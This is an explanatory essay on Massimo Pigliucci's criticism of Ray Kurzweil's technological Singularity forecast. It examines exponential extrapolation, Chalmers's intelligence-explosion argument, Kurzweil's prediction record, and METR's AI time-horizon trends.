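# Massimo Pigliucci's critique of Ray Kurzweil and the technological Singularity

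## Kurzweil's argument and how Pigliucci came to oppose it

The technological Singularity is a predicted period in which technological change, driven by machine intelligence, becomes so fast that it irreversibly transforms human life. Its best-known advocate is Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and futurist, who expects it around 2045. Massimo Pigliucci, a philosopher of science who first trained as an evolutionary biologist, criticized Kurzweil's forecast between 2009 and 2014 in blog posts, a podcast, a filmed debate and a book chapter. He argued that it is closer to pseudoscience and secular religion than to science. Pseudoscience here means claims that supporters present as science but that lack the evidence, theory or openness to refutation that science requires.

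Kurzweil began working with computers in 1960, at age twelve, according to *Machines of Loving Grace*, a book chapter on his life and ideas. He studied at MIT, where the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky became his mentor. His companies built text-recognition software and a reading machine for the blind. According to The New Republic's *The Machines Are Proving Ray Kurzweil Right*, he became friends with Stevie Wonder through the reading machine, and Wonder challenged him to make a synthesizer that sounded like acoustic instruments, which led to the Kurzweil 250. Pigliucci objects to Kurzweil's work as a futurist and does not dispute this record.

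Pigliucci holds doctorates in genetics, biology and philosophy, and in these years he taught philosophy at the City University of New York (CUNY) and ran the blog *Rationally Speaking*. Much of his philosophical work concerns the "demarcation problem", or how to tell science from pseudoscience. He wrote a popular book on it, *Nonsense on Stilts* (2010), and edited an academic collection with Maarten Boudry, *Philosophy of Pseudoscience* (2013). Kurzweil's proposed law covered both biological evolution and technology, so Pigliucci could assess it using his professional knowledge of evolution and of what makes a claim scientific.

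### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil bases his argument on what he calls the law of accelerating returns, the claim that evolutionary processes, including technology, speed up exponentially. In *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) says that people intuitively expect change to continue at the pace they have recently experienced. That would be linear growth, which adds a constant amount in each period. Exponential growth instead multiplies by a constant, and is hard to notice for a long time. In Kurzweil's illustration, lily pads that double every few days cover less than 1 percent of a lake, so the owner goes on vacation. While he is away, the pads double seven times, a 128-fold increase, and he returns to find the lake covered and the fish dead.

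Kurzweil argues that technology grows exponentially because each stage of an evolutionary process supplies the tools for building the next. For information technology, he adds an economic reason. As it becomes more cost-effective, people put more resources into improving it, so the growth rate itself increases. The computer industry consisted of a handful of projects in the 1940s. By 2005 its revenue exceeded a trillion dollars a year, and its research budgets had grown accordingly.

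For evidence Kurzweil plots milestones in the history of life and technology. One axis shows how long ago an event happened and the other how long it took for the next one to arrive, both on logarithmic scales. The points fall roughly on a straight line, from two billion years between the origin of life and cells down to fourteen years between the personal computer and the World Wide Web. To meet the charge that he picked the events to suit himself, he overlays fifteen lists from other sources, among them the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and Carl Sagan's "cosmic calendar", and reports the same trend. (Pigliucci regards the whole assemblage as arbitrary.)

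Kurzweil then arranges this history into six epochs, each of which uses the information-processing methods of the one before:

1. Physics and Chemistry, with information in atomic structures.
2. Biology and DNA.
3. Brains, with information in neural patterns.
4. Technology, with information in hardware and software designs.
5. The Merger of Human Technology with Human Intelligence.
6. The Universe Wakes Up, in which intelligence spreads out from Earth and reorganizes matter and energy for computation.

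The Singularity begins with the fifth epoch. It is the last two that have drawn the comparison with religion.

Kurzweil says that the "paradigm-shift rate", the rate at which people change their fundamental technical approaches, doubles every decade, while the power of information technology, measured by price-performance, speed, capacity and bandwidth, doubles about every year. His timetable for AI relies on the faster rate. He expected supercomputers to have enough hardware to emulate human intelligence by the end of the 2000s, personal computers to have the same capacity a decade later, and software models of human intelligence to be adequate by the mid-2020s. By the end of the 2020s, computers would pass the Turing test, in which a judge converses by text and cannot tell the machine from a person. After that, machines could redesign themselves, and people would merge with them. Before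 the middle of the century, the growth curve would look vertical, though Kurzweil says it would stay finite.

### Twenty thousand years in a century

Kurzweil derives the chapter's most quoted number from the slower speed, a paradigm-shift rate that doubles every decade. He writes that the twenty-first century will therefore bring on the order of 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000, about a thousand times what the twentieth century achieved. He repeats the figure in the article *Reinventing humanity*.

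It is easy to check. Set the rate of progress in 2000 to 1, so that one calendar year brings one "year of progress". With a doubling every ten years, the rate t years later is 2^(t/10). Total progress over the century is the area under that curve, the integral from 0 to 100:

(10 / ln 2) × (2^10 − 1) ≈ 14.43 × 1,023 ≈ 14,800 years.

That is about a quarter less than Kurzweil's figure. Applying the rate reached at the end of each decade to the whole decade closes the gap, giving 10 × (2 + 4 + … + 1,024) = 20,460. Kurzweil probably counted in a similar way, because the same shortcut reproduces two of his other numbers.

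| Quantity | Kurzweil | Integral | Each decade at its closing rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twentieth century, in years of progress at the 2000 rate | about 20 | 14.4 | 20.0 |
| Calendar years needed for 100 years of progress | 25 | 29.9 | 25 |
| Twenty-first century, in years of progress | about 20,000 | 14,759 | 20,460 |
| Ratio of the two centuries | about 1,000 | 1,024 | 1,024 |

The discrepancy barely weakens Kurzweil's argument, since the thousandfold ratio is the same either way. By the integral, the first fifty years of the century account for about 450 of the 14,800 years of progress, or 3 percent, and the 2090s alone account for half. The headline number therefore depends almost entirely on the doubling continuing to the end of the century. Calculating it also requires assuming that "progress" is a quantity with a rate, which Pigliucci doubts.

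### What the 2024 book keeps and changes

In the 2005 chapter, Kurzweil gives approximate dates, "the end of the 2020s" and "before the middle of this century". The exact years associated with him are 2029 for human-level AI and 2045 for the Singularity. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), he stands by both years, tracing 2029 to his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* and 2045 to *The Singularity Is Near*. He also keeps the six epochs, and now says the fifth begins when a machine passes the Turing test.

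In the introduction to the new book, Kurzweil narrows the law to the claim that information technologies get exponentially cheaper because each advance makes the next one easier to design. He now puts the doubling time for the price-performance of computing at about sixteen months, up from about a year in 2005. He reports that a dollar buys about 11,200 times as much computing power as it did when the earlier book came out, which is what a sixteen-month doubling time yields over eighteen years. Doubling every twelve months would have yielded a factor of about 262,000.

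Kurzweil also now describes the Singularity more concretely, as the point at which people extend their brains with layers of virtual neurons in the cloud and become millions of times more intelligent. He stresses that the word is a metaphor for a change that present-day minds cannot comprehend, and that he does not predict an infinite rate of anything.

### Three ideas under one name

Some people use the word "Singularity" differently from Kurzweil. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who later debated Pigliucci, complained in 2007 that people were mixing up separate theses. His essay *Three Major Singularity Schools*, written that year for the blog of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, divides them into three schools, each with a modest core claim and a strong one.

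Kurzweil belongs to the accelerating change school, whose core claim is that technological advances speed up further advances, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change to expect. According to the strong version, this change follows smooth curves, usually exponential, so forecasters can date future inventions fairly precisely.

The "event horizon" school is named after the boundary of a black hole, beyond which an outside observer can see nothing. It comes from Vernor Vinge, the mathematician and science-fiction writer who brought the term "singularity" into use in the 1980s. Vinge thought that once technology improves on human intelligence, the future will differ in kind from anything before. In the strong version of this claim, the future becomes absolutely unpredictable, because knowing what a superhuman mind would do requires at least equal intelligence.

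Yudkowsky places himself and the statistician I. J. Good in the remaining school, the intelligence explosion. Its core claim is that intelligence produces technology, so technology that raises intelligence creates a feedback loop. In the strong version, each improvement triggers on average more than one further improvement of similar size, like a nuclear chain reaction, until the process reaches physical limits. This growth need not follow a smooth curve.

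Yudkowsky argues that the three schools' core claims support one another but their strong claims conflict. Extending today's trend in computer chips to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, contradicts Vinge's claim that no one can predict that far. It also contradicts the strong intelligence explosion, in which progress after that arrival runs much faster than the old trend. Kurzweil's 2005 chapter draws on all three schools. He quotes Vinge and Good at length and says that people cannot look past the Singularity's event horizon, but he also forecasts that by 2100 nonbiological intelligence will be trillions of trillions of times more powerful than human intelligence. He is aware of the tension, and replies that human powers of abstraction are enough to make meaningful statements about what lies beyond the horizon.

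### Good's argument and Chalmers's version

The intelligence explosion has the most explicit argument behind it. Good, who had broken codes with Alan Turing during the Second World War, published it in 1965. He defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones again, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. Kurzweil and others drop this condition when they quote him, though *Machines of Loving Grace* gives it in full.

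David Chalmers, a philosopher best known for his work on consciousness, turned this into a formal argument. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, uses three labels. AI is artificial intelligence at least at the level of an average human. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The argument then has three premises:

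1. Before long, there will be AI.
2. Once there is AI, AI+ will follow soon after.
3. Once there is AI+, AI++ will follow soon after.

It follows that there will be AI++ before too long. Chalmers qualifies every line of the argument with "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a lack of motivation, a deliberate ban, or a disaster like nuclear war. Chalmers takes "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades, a far looser schedule than Kurzweil's. He also assumes at first, for simplicity, that a single measure can assign an intelligence value to any system.

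Chalmers distinguishes all this from what he calls a speed explosion. Suppose hardware designers need two years to double the speed of computers, and the designers are themselves AIs running on those computers. The first doubling takes two years. The designers now think twice as fast, so the next takes one year, then six months, then three. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to four years, by which time speed would be infinite if physics allowed it. Kurzweil's exponential, by contrast, has a finite value at every date. Chalmers notes that either explosion could happen without the other.

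### Pigliucci's texts, 2009 to 2014

Pigliucci came to Kurzweil through transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to radically alter human bodies and minds, for example to end ageing.

- **July 2009.** In *The Problems With Transhumanism*, Pigliucci answers an article by the transhumanist Kyle Munkittrick on whether ageing is a moral good. He writes that he had been thinking of taking on the movement for a while, and that he distrusts utopias of any kind. Munkittrick (2009), in *Is Anti-Aging a Moral Good, continued*, replied point by point on July 21.
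- **Later in 2009.** Pigliucci heard Chalmers speak on the Singularity at CUNY and wrote a scornful post accusing him of mere extrapolation, that is, of predicting future values by extending a past trend. The philosopher Richard Brown, who was also in the audience, disputed that account in *The Singularity, Again*.
- **2010.** Pigliucci and Yudkowsky debated the Singularity on film.
- **2010.** On an episode of the *Rationally Speaking* podcast, Julia Galef defined transhumanism as the pursuit of science and technology to improve the human condition. Galef (2010) recalls Pigliucci asking whether it amounted to anything more than that, since so far it seemed uncontroversial.
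- **October 4, 2010.** Pigliucci (2010), in *Why we don’t need transhumanism*, responded to Galef's defence of the movement.
- **April 11, 2011.** Pigliucci (2011), in *Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity*, worked through the first chapter of *The Singularity Is Near* and called its author a crank.
- **2014.** Pigliucci contributed a chapter to the collection *Intelligence Unbound* against mind uploading, the proposed transfer or copying of a person's mind from a brain to a computer.

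Readers of the 2011 post raised Yudkowsky's distinction almost immediately. One agreed with nearly all of the post but complained that it had defeated only "the silliest person in the room" and had not addressed the intelligence explosion. Pigliucci answered that Kurzweil was by far the most visible person in the room. He told another commenter that Chalmers cites Kurzweil abundantly, and that he could not see how an intelligence explosion could happen without accelerating change. He may well be right about the explosion itself, which would be a very rapid acceleration. But Good's argument requires only one machine that is better than people at designing machines, not a long exponential trend leading up to the explosion. Refuting Kurzweil's charts would not rule out such a machine.

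## Whether exponential trends can be extrapolated

Kurzweil's dates depend on growth curves continuing for decades beyond the last data point. In a 2009 post, written after he heard Chalmers speak at CUNY, Pigliucci wrote that "extrapolation is a really bad way of making predictions" unless the forecaster can be fairly sure of understanding what causes the trend. He added that we lack this understanding in the case of intelligence. A reader of the post gave the example of competitive cyclists, who have been getting faster for a century and, on a suitably drawn curve, would eventually exceed the speed of sound.

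The cycling example is silly because everyone knows roughly why cyclists got faster and what will stop them. Nobody has comparable knowledge about intelligence, which equally undermines confident forecasts that machine intelligence will keep growing and that it will stop.

Richard Brown denies that the objection applies to Chalmers. Chalmers said at the talk that he had not used the word "extrapolation", but Pigliucci's colleagues told Pigliucci that Chalmers had used it several times. In *The Singularity, Again*, Brown says he cannot remember and thinks it does not matter. On his account, Chalmers starts from the fact that the blind process of evolution produced human intelligence, so deliberate human design should be able to do at least as well. If people succeed by a method that they can extend, such as guided artificial evolution, a series of small improvements would take the resulting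 systems past human level, and the improved systems would be better at designing AI. This argument does not rely on trends in computing speed.

Brown is right about the logic. Evolution also counts against Pigliucci's demand for causal understanding, at least as a condition for building intelligence, because it produced intelligence without any. But the argument can't be used to date AI's arrival. Evolution took billions of years, so Chalmers needs some estimate of how fast research moves to support his premise that AI will arrive within centuries. The obvious evidence is how fast research has moved so far. Kurzweil needs such an estimate far more, because he names specific years, 2029 and 2045.

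### A curve that levels off

A quantity that starts at 1 and doubles every year reaches 2^t after t years. A logistic curve grows almost identically at first but slows as it nears a ceiling, as bacteria in a dish do when the food runs out. If it starts at 1 and has a ceiling of K, its value after t years is K / (1 + (K − 1) × 2^(−t)).

| Year | Exponential | Logistic, ceiling 1,000 | Logistic, ceiling 1,000,000 |
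|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 32 | 31 | 32 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 | 1,023 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 970 | 31,728 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 999 | 511,856 |

At year 5 the exponential and the lower logistic curve differ by 3 percent, which ordinary measurement error would hide. By year 15 the exponential is more than thirty times larger. With the higher ceiling, even ten years of nearly perfect data would not separate the curves. To tell which curve applies, a forecaster needs information about the ceiling from a source other than the early data.

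Kurzweil accepts that any single technology levels off, but he argues that another then takes over, as transistors did from vacuum tubes, so the overall curve keeps rising. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, analyzed the case in which overall capability is the product of several technologies, each with its own logistic curve and starting time. In that case, growth is exponential until the first technology starts to level off. The growth rate then falls as each technology levels off, and the total is nearly flat after the last one does. Growth stays exponential only if new inventions arrive as fast as old ones level off. Kurzweil's argument assumes that they will keep doing so, and a smooth curve in the past is only weak evidence for that.

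An exponential curve does not single out 2045 or any other date, because it is finite at every date and has no natural bend. In the table, years 10 to 20 repeat years 0 to 10 multiplied by 1,024. The "knee" that people see in such charts moves when someone rescales the vertical axis. To date the Singularity, a forecaster must therefore choose a level of technology that counts as the Singularity. A level a thousand times higher arrives ten years later if computing doubles every year, or about thirteen years later with the sixteen-month doubling time that Kurzweil now uses.

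### Milestones, scales and evolution

In April 2011 Pigliucci turned from extrapolation in general to Kurzweil's evidence, complaining that Kurzweil had made up all six diagrams in the chapter. One contains no data, and the others line up "canonical milestones". One of those puts the Milky Way, the first flowering plants and rock art on the same line as the origin of life and the transistor. Pigliucci asked whether this was meant to suggest a plan.

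"Made up" is too strong for milestones that Kurzweil took from published lists, but their selection is still a problem, and a deeper one than Pigliucci describes. The gap between a milestone and the next one can never be longer than the milestone's age. If people recall recent history in finer detail than remote history, the gap will tend to be a roughly constant fraction of the age, which produces a straight line on logarithmic axes. The two ends of Kurzweil's line fit this pattern well. Life is nearly four billion years old, and he puts the next milestone two billion years after it began. The personal computer was about thirty years old when he wrote, and he gives the gap after it as fourteen years. Both gaps are about half the milestone's age. A historian in 1800 could have drawn much the same line, with the acceleration culminating in 1800. Adding more lists does not help if their compilers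 all recalled recent history in finer detail.

Pigliucci also doubted that anyone can measure "technological change" on one coherent scale. Microprocessor speed is measurable, but it is only one aspect of technology. A hostile commenter on Pigliucci's post replied that measuring a few aspects is just sampling, like estimating a bird population from part of a forest. The comparison fails because birds can all be counted in the same unit, while chip prices, crop yields and cancer survival have no common unit, so any total depends on weights that somebody has to choose. The commenter was right that Kurzweil's other charts contain a great deal of data, mostly on the price and performance of information technology, and Pigliucci did not answer that point.

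Kurzweil writes that exponential growth is a feature of any evolutionary process, and that technological evolution continues biological evolution. Pigliucci, a biologist, replied that biological evolution has not been accelerating over its billions of years in any scientifically sensible way. He added that "evolution" means different things in the two cases, since technology requires intelligent designers. One reader who otherwise defended Kurzweil agreed with Pigliucci about biology, but cited LEDs and camera megapixels as things that do seem to grow exponentially.

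The concession weakens Kurzweil's case less than it might seem, because his separate economic argument about computing does not depend on biology. But he can no longer appeal to a law with a record of billions of years, which would have been a good reason to trust it for another forty years.

Pigliucci called the claim that the paradigm-shift rate doubles every decade "pure nonsense on stilts." He says that "paradigm shift" is Thomas Kuhn's term and has a fairly well understood, if controversial, meaning in the philosophy of science, but that elsewhere it means any major change, arbitrarily defined. Kurzweil derives his figure of 20,000 years of progress from this rate, and calculating it requires shifts that can be counted. He defines a paradigm shift as a change in fundamental technical approach, which leaves open whether the smartphone was one shift, several or none.

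Pigliucci's objection to Kurzweil's definition of the Singularity is weaker. He says we have already been through several singularities by that definition. Farming and printing would probably qualify. This is a fair criticism of Kurzweil's wording, but the forecast includes much that has never happened before. The printing press would not meet Kurzweil's 2024 description, in which people extend their brains into the cloud.

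### Kurzweil's record

Pigliucci thinks that futurists are consistently and spectacularly wrong. His evidence about Kurzweil comes from John Rennie, a science journalist and former editor in chief of *Scientific American*. Rennie's *IEEE Spectrum* article, *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism*, opens with Kurzweil's claim in a 2005 talk that "by 2010 computers will disappear." Kurzweil said they would be in clothing and the environment and would write images directly to the retina.

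Taken literally, this was false. Kurzweil could reply that he meant that phones, cars and clothes would take over many of the computer's functions. Rennie argued that on this reading the computer had already disappeared when Kurzweil spoke, as the BlackBerry smartphone and the Palm-based Treo both came out in 2002. He found a similar problem with Kurzweil's celebrated 1990 prediction of a networked society, because France had been giving telephone subscribers free Minitel terminals since 1981. He concluded that most of the predictions have so many loopholes that they "border on the unfalsifiable".

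Kurzweil defended his record in January 2010, after the blogger Michael Anissimov listed seven of his predictions for 2009 that seemed wrong. He objected that *The Age of Spiritual Machines* contained 108 predictions and that picking out seven was selection bias. By his own count, 89 were entirely correct, 13 were "essentially correct", meaning they would come true within a few years, three were partially correct, two were about ten years off, and one was wrong. That is a success rate of 82.4 percent, or 94.4 percent if the "essentially correct" predictions are included.

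The complaint about selection is reasonable, but the grading is generous. According to IEEE Spectrum, Kurzweil defended a prediction about displays built into eyeglasses on the grounds that some existed and that he had never said they would be common. He *had* said that three-dimensional chips would be common. Rennie quotes a market survey that expected them to hold only about 6 percent of the non-memory market by 2015. A forecaster who decides afterwards what the words meant will nearly always score well. (Kurzweil also objected to Rennie's article, making much of the word "foolproof", which an editor had inserted by mistake.)

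Kurzweil has bet the computing pioneer Mitchell Kapor $20,000 that an AI will pass as human by 2029. This forecast leaves him less room for reinterpretation than his others, because Kapor has an interest in holding him to the terms.

### Whether it is pseudoscience

Pigliucci asked in the title of his post whether Kurzweil was a "visionary genius or pseudoscientific crank", and concluded that he was the latter. Part of his reason was that the co-author of one of Kurzweil's health books promotes homeopathy, which has no bearing on the Singularity. He did not apply a general test of pseudoscience in the post, but he published one two years later in his chapter of *Philosophy of Pseudoscience*. He rates a field there by its empirical support and the coherence of its theory. Both are matters of degree, so there is no sharp boundary between science and pseudoscience, but a pseudoscience does badly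 on both.

By this test, Kurzweil's claims deserve different verdicts. Decades of data show the price of computing falling, and an economist would recognize the mechanism. Kurzweil has also lengthened his estimate of the doubling time, as people ordinarily do with an empirical claim. The label does fit his universal law of evolution, because its only evidence is the milestone charts and its theory conflicts with biology. It fits at least as well his claim that the universe will "wake up".

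Kurzweil's timetable for AI falls somewhere between the two. He had good data on hardware but, as Pigliucci argued in 2009, no established theory of how hardware produces intelligence. "Speculation" seems a fairer word for the timetable than "pseudoscience".

Readers of the 2011 post repeatedly raised the intelligence explosion. One, Ian Pollock, said he objected only if anyone thought they had refuted the more coherent scenarios by proxy. Pigliucci replied "point taken". After reading Yudkowsky's essay on three schools of Singularity thought, Pigliucci said that all three seemed "nuts" to him for slightly different reasons, which he did not explain, and asked what Pollock found compelling in Yudkowsky's school.

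Pigliucci told another commenter that AI might or might not be able to design better AI, and that there were very likely limits, so the process would eventually stop. The hostile commenter asked how that differed from the predictions he was mocking. Pigliucci's prediction is much more modest, and physics makes some limit nearly certain. But the argument is about where the limit lies, because a process that stops far above human intelligence would still be an intelligence explosion.

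Another reader, Alex SL, gave a more specific reason to expect a slow process. A machine that improves itself would have to build and test each new version, and thinking faster does not make experiments run faster. Pigliucci said this kind of causal argument was missing, and it applies to Good's scenario as well as Kurzweil's charts. But a machine could make and test software changes much faster than it could run physical experiments, so the argument probably does not rule out the Singularity, although Alex SL thought it did.

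### METR's time horizons

Kurzweil's best data in 2005 were about hardware. Since 2025 there has been a widely cited chart of what AI systems can actually do, from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates them. METR times skilled professionals on tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, then runs AI systems on the same tasks. A system's time horizon is the length of task, in human time, that it completes half the time. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, give the curve that METR originally fitted for each system:

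log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t. Setting p to one half gives a horizon of 2^(α/β). GPT-4, released in 2023, has a horizon of about four minutes.

The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long a system can work unattended, and a system cannot necessarily do every job as long as its horizon. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. On tasks between 90 minutes and three hours long, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and varied on the rest. The tasks are also tidier than most real work. They are self-contained, a program can score them, and the people METR times have no more background on them than a new hire would.

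Forecasters have extended this trend for long enough to check the results. In March 2025, when the best horizon was about an hour, METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* put the doubling time since 2019 at about seven months. Twenty more months at that pace gives about seven hours. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models had reached up to 27 hours, nearly four times what the extrapolation predicted, on a new and harder set of tasks, with a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

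Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, has been wrong in that direction too. In January 2026 her median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours. By early March METR's estimate for a single new model was about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) then raised her guess to over 100 hours. Her first forecast looks closer to the November figure than her second, though the comparison is loose because the tasks changed.

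The forecast of a plateau did worst. In February 2026, Ge and colleagues fitted a logistic curve to METR's data and put its turning point in June 2025. A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at the turning point, and GPT-5 came out two months after that date, so GPT-5's horizon implies a ceiling of roughly five hours at most. Less than a month after the date on the preprint, METR estimated a new model's horizon at about 12 hours. Ge and colleagues had said that they were not offering a rigorous forecast, only showing how fragile the exponential ones were, and that data alone could not rule out either curve. METR similarly says that small changes in the data can produce wildly different ceilings when a logistic curve is fitted only to its early part.

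This counts against Pigliucci's rule as he stated it. Nobody had a good theory of why time horizons grow, but for a year or two, extrapolating the trend still predicted them better than assuming it would flatten.

His complaint about scales has held up better. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes are nearly equal in difficulty for AI systems. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that nobody can say whether AI is "improving exponentially" without a scale on which each unit is the same amount of improvement, as a degree is for temperature, and that no such scale exists. The doubling time of the time horizon does seem solid. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, varied how the human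 times were treated, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10 percent. However, a systematic error in those times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3.

It is less clear how far the trend extends beyond tasks that a program can score. METR's update also included tasks that require judgment, such as designing new AI evaluations. METR's staff considered none of the models' evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared extrapolations of METR's chart with figures from work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolated task lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Critics have questioned Naam's use of a separate capability index to extend the chart, but the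 index would have to be very inaccurate to explain a gap of that size.

The exponential trend still lacks a causal explanation. METR's model of success does not use release dates, and Nguyen and Fithian call the exponential growth "entirely empirical". *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), which applies METR's method to mathematical puzzles, likewise treats the fitted curve as a convenient form and does not model how a system solves problems. Researchers do know some of the inputs. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), the computing power used to train leading models has grown four- to sixfold a year since 2010. Ge and colleagues attribute the trend's early growth to larger models and more data, and its later growth to training models to reason step by step. If they are right, the smooth trend has had two different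 causes, and its past smoothness is little help in judging whether a third will emerge.

Kurzweil expected researchers to reach human-level AI by reverse engineering the brain, so his explanation will have been wrong even if his 2029 date turns out to be right.

Not knowing the causes of the trend did limited damage to forecasts a year or two ahead, but the error compounds over longer periods. A seven-month doubling time multiplies the time horizon by about 380 in five years, and a 3.6-month doubling time by about 104,000. METR has measured both doubling times within two years, and Kurzweil's date for the Singularity, 2045, is nineteen years away.

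## Whether intelligence is a single quantity that can grow

Chalmers's argument doesn't require a smooth trend, but it does require that intelligence can grow. The claim that AI+ will follow AI depends on some way of ranking systems by intelligence, and Pigliucci doubts that anyone has one.

In his 2009 post, Pigliucci made four complaints about Chalmers's talk. Chalmers had refused to define AI, AI+ or AI++, which Pigliucci considered a "pretty grave sin" in a philosophy talk. Chalmers gave no positive reasons for his premises and so left doubters to prove him wrong. He also made an exception for all "defeaters", a qualification Pigliucci paraphrased as "X is true (unless something proves X not to be true)." When audience members asked about measuring intelligence, Chalmers replied that his argument depended only on a quantity "G", related to some set of cognitive capacities by some mathematical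 function, but he did not specify the quantity, the capacities or the function.

The complaint about defeaters fails against the paper Chalmers published the next year. There he counts as defeaters only things that stop systems from using a capacity they have, and he notes that including anything that might prevent a singularity would make the conclusion nearly trivial. If researchers built a human-level AI and found that neither they nor it could design anything better, that would refute the argument under his definition, so the argument isn't empty. But Chalmers admits that a shortage of resources could count as either a defeater or a lack of capacity, so a defender could blame a stalled intelligence explosion on a lack of electricity and claim that the argument still holds.

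Chalmers also supports his premises in the paper by arguing that the brain is a machine, and that people will eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour, which would give them AI. To get from AI to AI+, they need a method that they can improve. Biological reproduction produces human-level intelligence, but it isn't such a method, because finding better ways to have sex doesn't make the resulting children more intelligent. Machine learning probably is such a method, because people can usually improve a learning algorithm. In a 2012 reply to 26 commentaries, Chalmers gave his argument from evolution a secondary role, partly because evolution may have needed more complexity than people can reproduce.

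Chalmers defines his terms in the paper, and a reader of the 2009 post said that he also did so in a recording of the talk. But his definitions help less, because "more intelligent than the most intelligent human" means something only if intelligence is comparable between people and machines. In a comment on his own 2011 post, Pigliucci called this the "big elephant" in the room. He said believers assume that intelligence is one kind of thing, that it is entirely a matter of computation, and that people can measure it on a fairly simple, monotonic scale, which runs in one direction from less to more.

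### What G has to do

Chalmers uses a capacity he calls G to state the argument without the word "intelligence", though G sounds evasive in Pigliucci's account. The argument requires that people can build systems with more G than they have themselves, and that any increase in G brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to build systems with G. It also requires a second capacity, H, that people care about and that rises when G rises far enough. His examples are programming ability for G and some specific kind of reasoning for H.

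G′ is the highest level of G that a system can create. If people create a system with δ times their own G, where δ is greater than 1, and G′ rises at least in proportion to G, then that system can create one with at least δ² times the human level. After n generations, the level is at least δⁿ times the human level. If each generation improves on the last by 10 percent, the forty-ninth has more than a hundred times the human level. If the gains instead halve each time, from 10 percent to 5 to 2.5 and so on, G never reaches 22 percent above the human level, however many generations follow.

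Chalmers calls the assumption of proportionate gains the proportionality thesis and considers it the most crucial one in the argument, but his evidence for it is weak. He says the difference in design ability between Turing and an average human was relatively small, yet Turing designed a computer and the average human designs nothing important.

In 2012 Chalmers repeated a parody he had heard from a teacher in one of his audiences. A "superteacher" who surpassed everyone at teaching would also be better at teaching teachers, so there should be a "teaching explosion", which nobody expects. Chalmers suggests that the limits of the brain would bring diminishing returns, and that designing AI might differ from teaching in this respect. That is possible, but anyone who relies on this difference has to show that it exists.

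By using G, Chalmers avoids the complaint that intelligence may be several things, because programming ability alone is enough to start the argument, but he still faces the complaint about the scale. The proportionality thesis is a claim about ratios, so it needs more than a ranking. In chess, for example, a lead of 400 Elo points means odds of about ten to one, so a player who rises from 2,000 to 2,400 has improved by 20 percent in rating and tenfold in odds against a fixed opponent. Chalmers concedes that if the argument works on one measure of intelligence, it almost certainly fails on some rescaled version, such as a logarithm. He therefore restricts the argument to measures that agree well enough with intuition, but intuition seems a poor guide to whether one machine is twice or ten times as intelligent as another.

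A rise in G might also bring little else that people care about. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and many psychologists attribute this to a general intelligence they call g. Chalmers accepts that abilities that go together in people may not go together in machines. Even if they did go together in machines, the correlation would be hard to interpret, because training a larger model tends to improve many abilities at once.

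The philosopher Daniel Dennett objected that any measure of intelligence that humans devised would be too human-centred. Chalmers replied that such a measure would at least capture something humans care about, so an explosion in it would still matter enormously. That seems right, so the argument does not need a perfect definition of intelligence, though it still needs a scale.

### Computing power and algorithms

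Pigliucci also asked what the "I" in AI stood for. If the argument starts from growth in computing power, he wrote, it should stay with computing power, which is not at all the same as intelligence. Machines already greatly exceeded the human mind in power and speed, in his view, and were nowhere near intelligent, so something else had to be missing. He gave a reader the example of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. If computing power were intelligence, Deep Blue would be vastly more intelligent than Kasparov, when it was only better at chess. (Another reader denied even that. Deep Blue had lost the first match, and most grandmasters put its win in the second down to Kasparov's uncharacteristically risky strategy.)

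Chalmers agreed that computing power was not enough. He thought software was the biggest bottleneck, that no one had come close to finding the right algorithms, and that hardware trends were therefore a bad guide to when AI would arrive. He said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades. Both men were right about computing power, but it has since mattered a great deal, because researchers found learning algorithms that work better with more of it.

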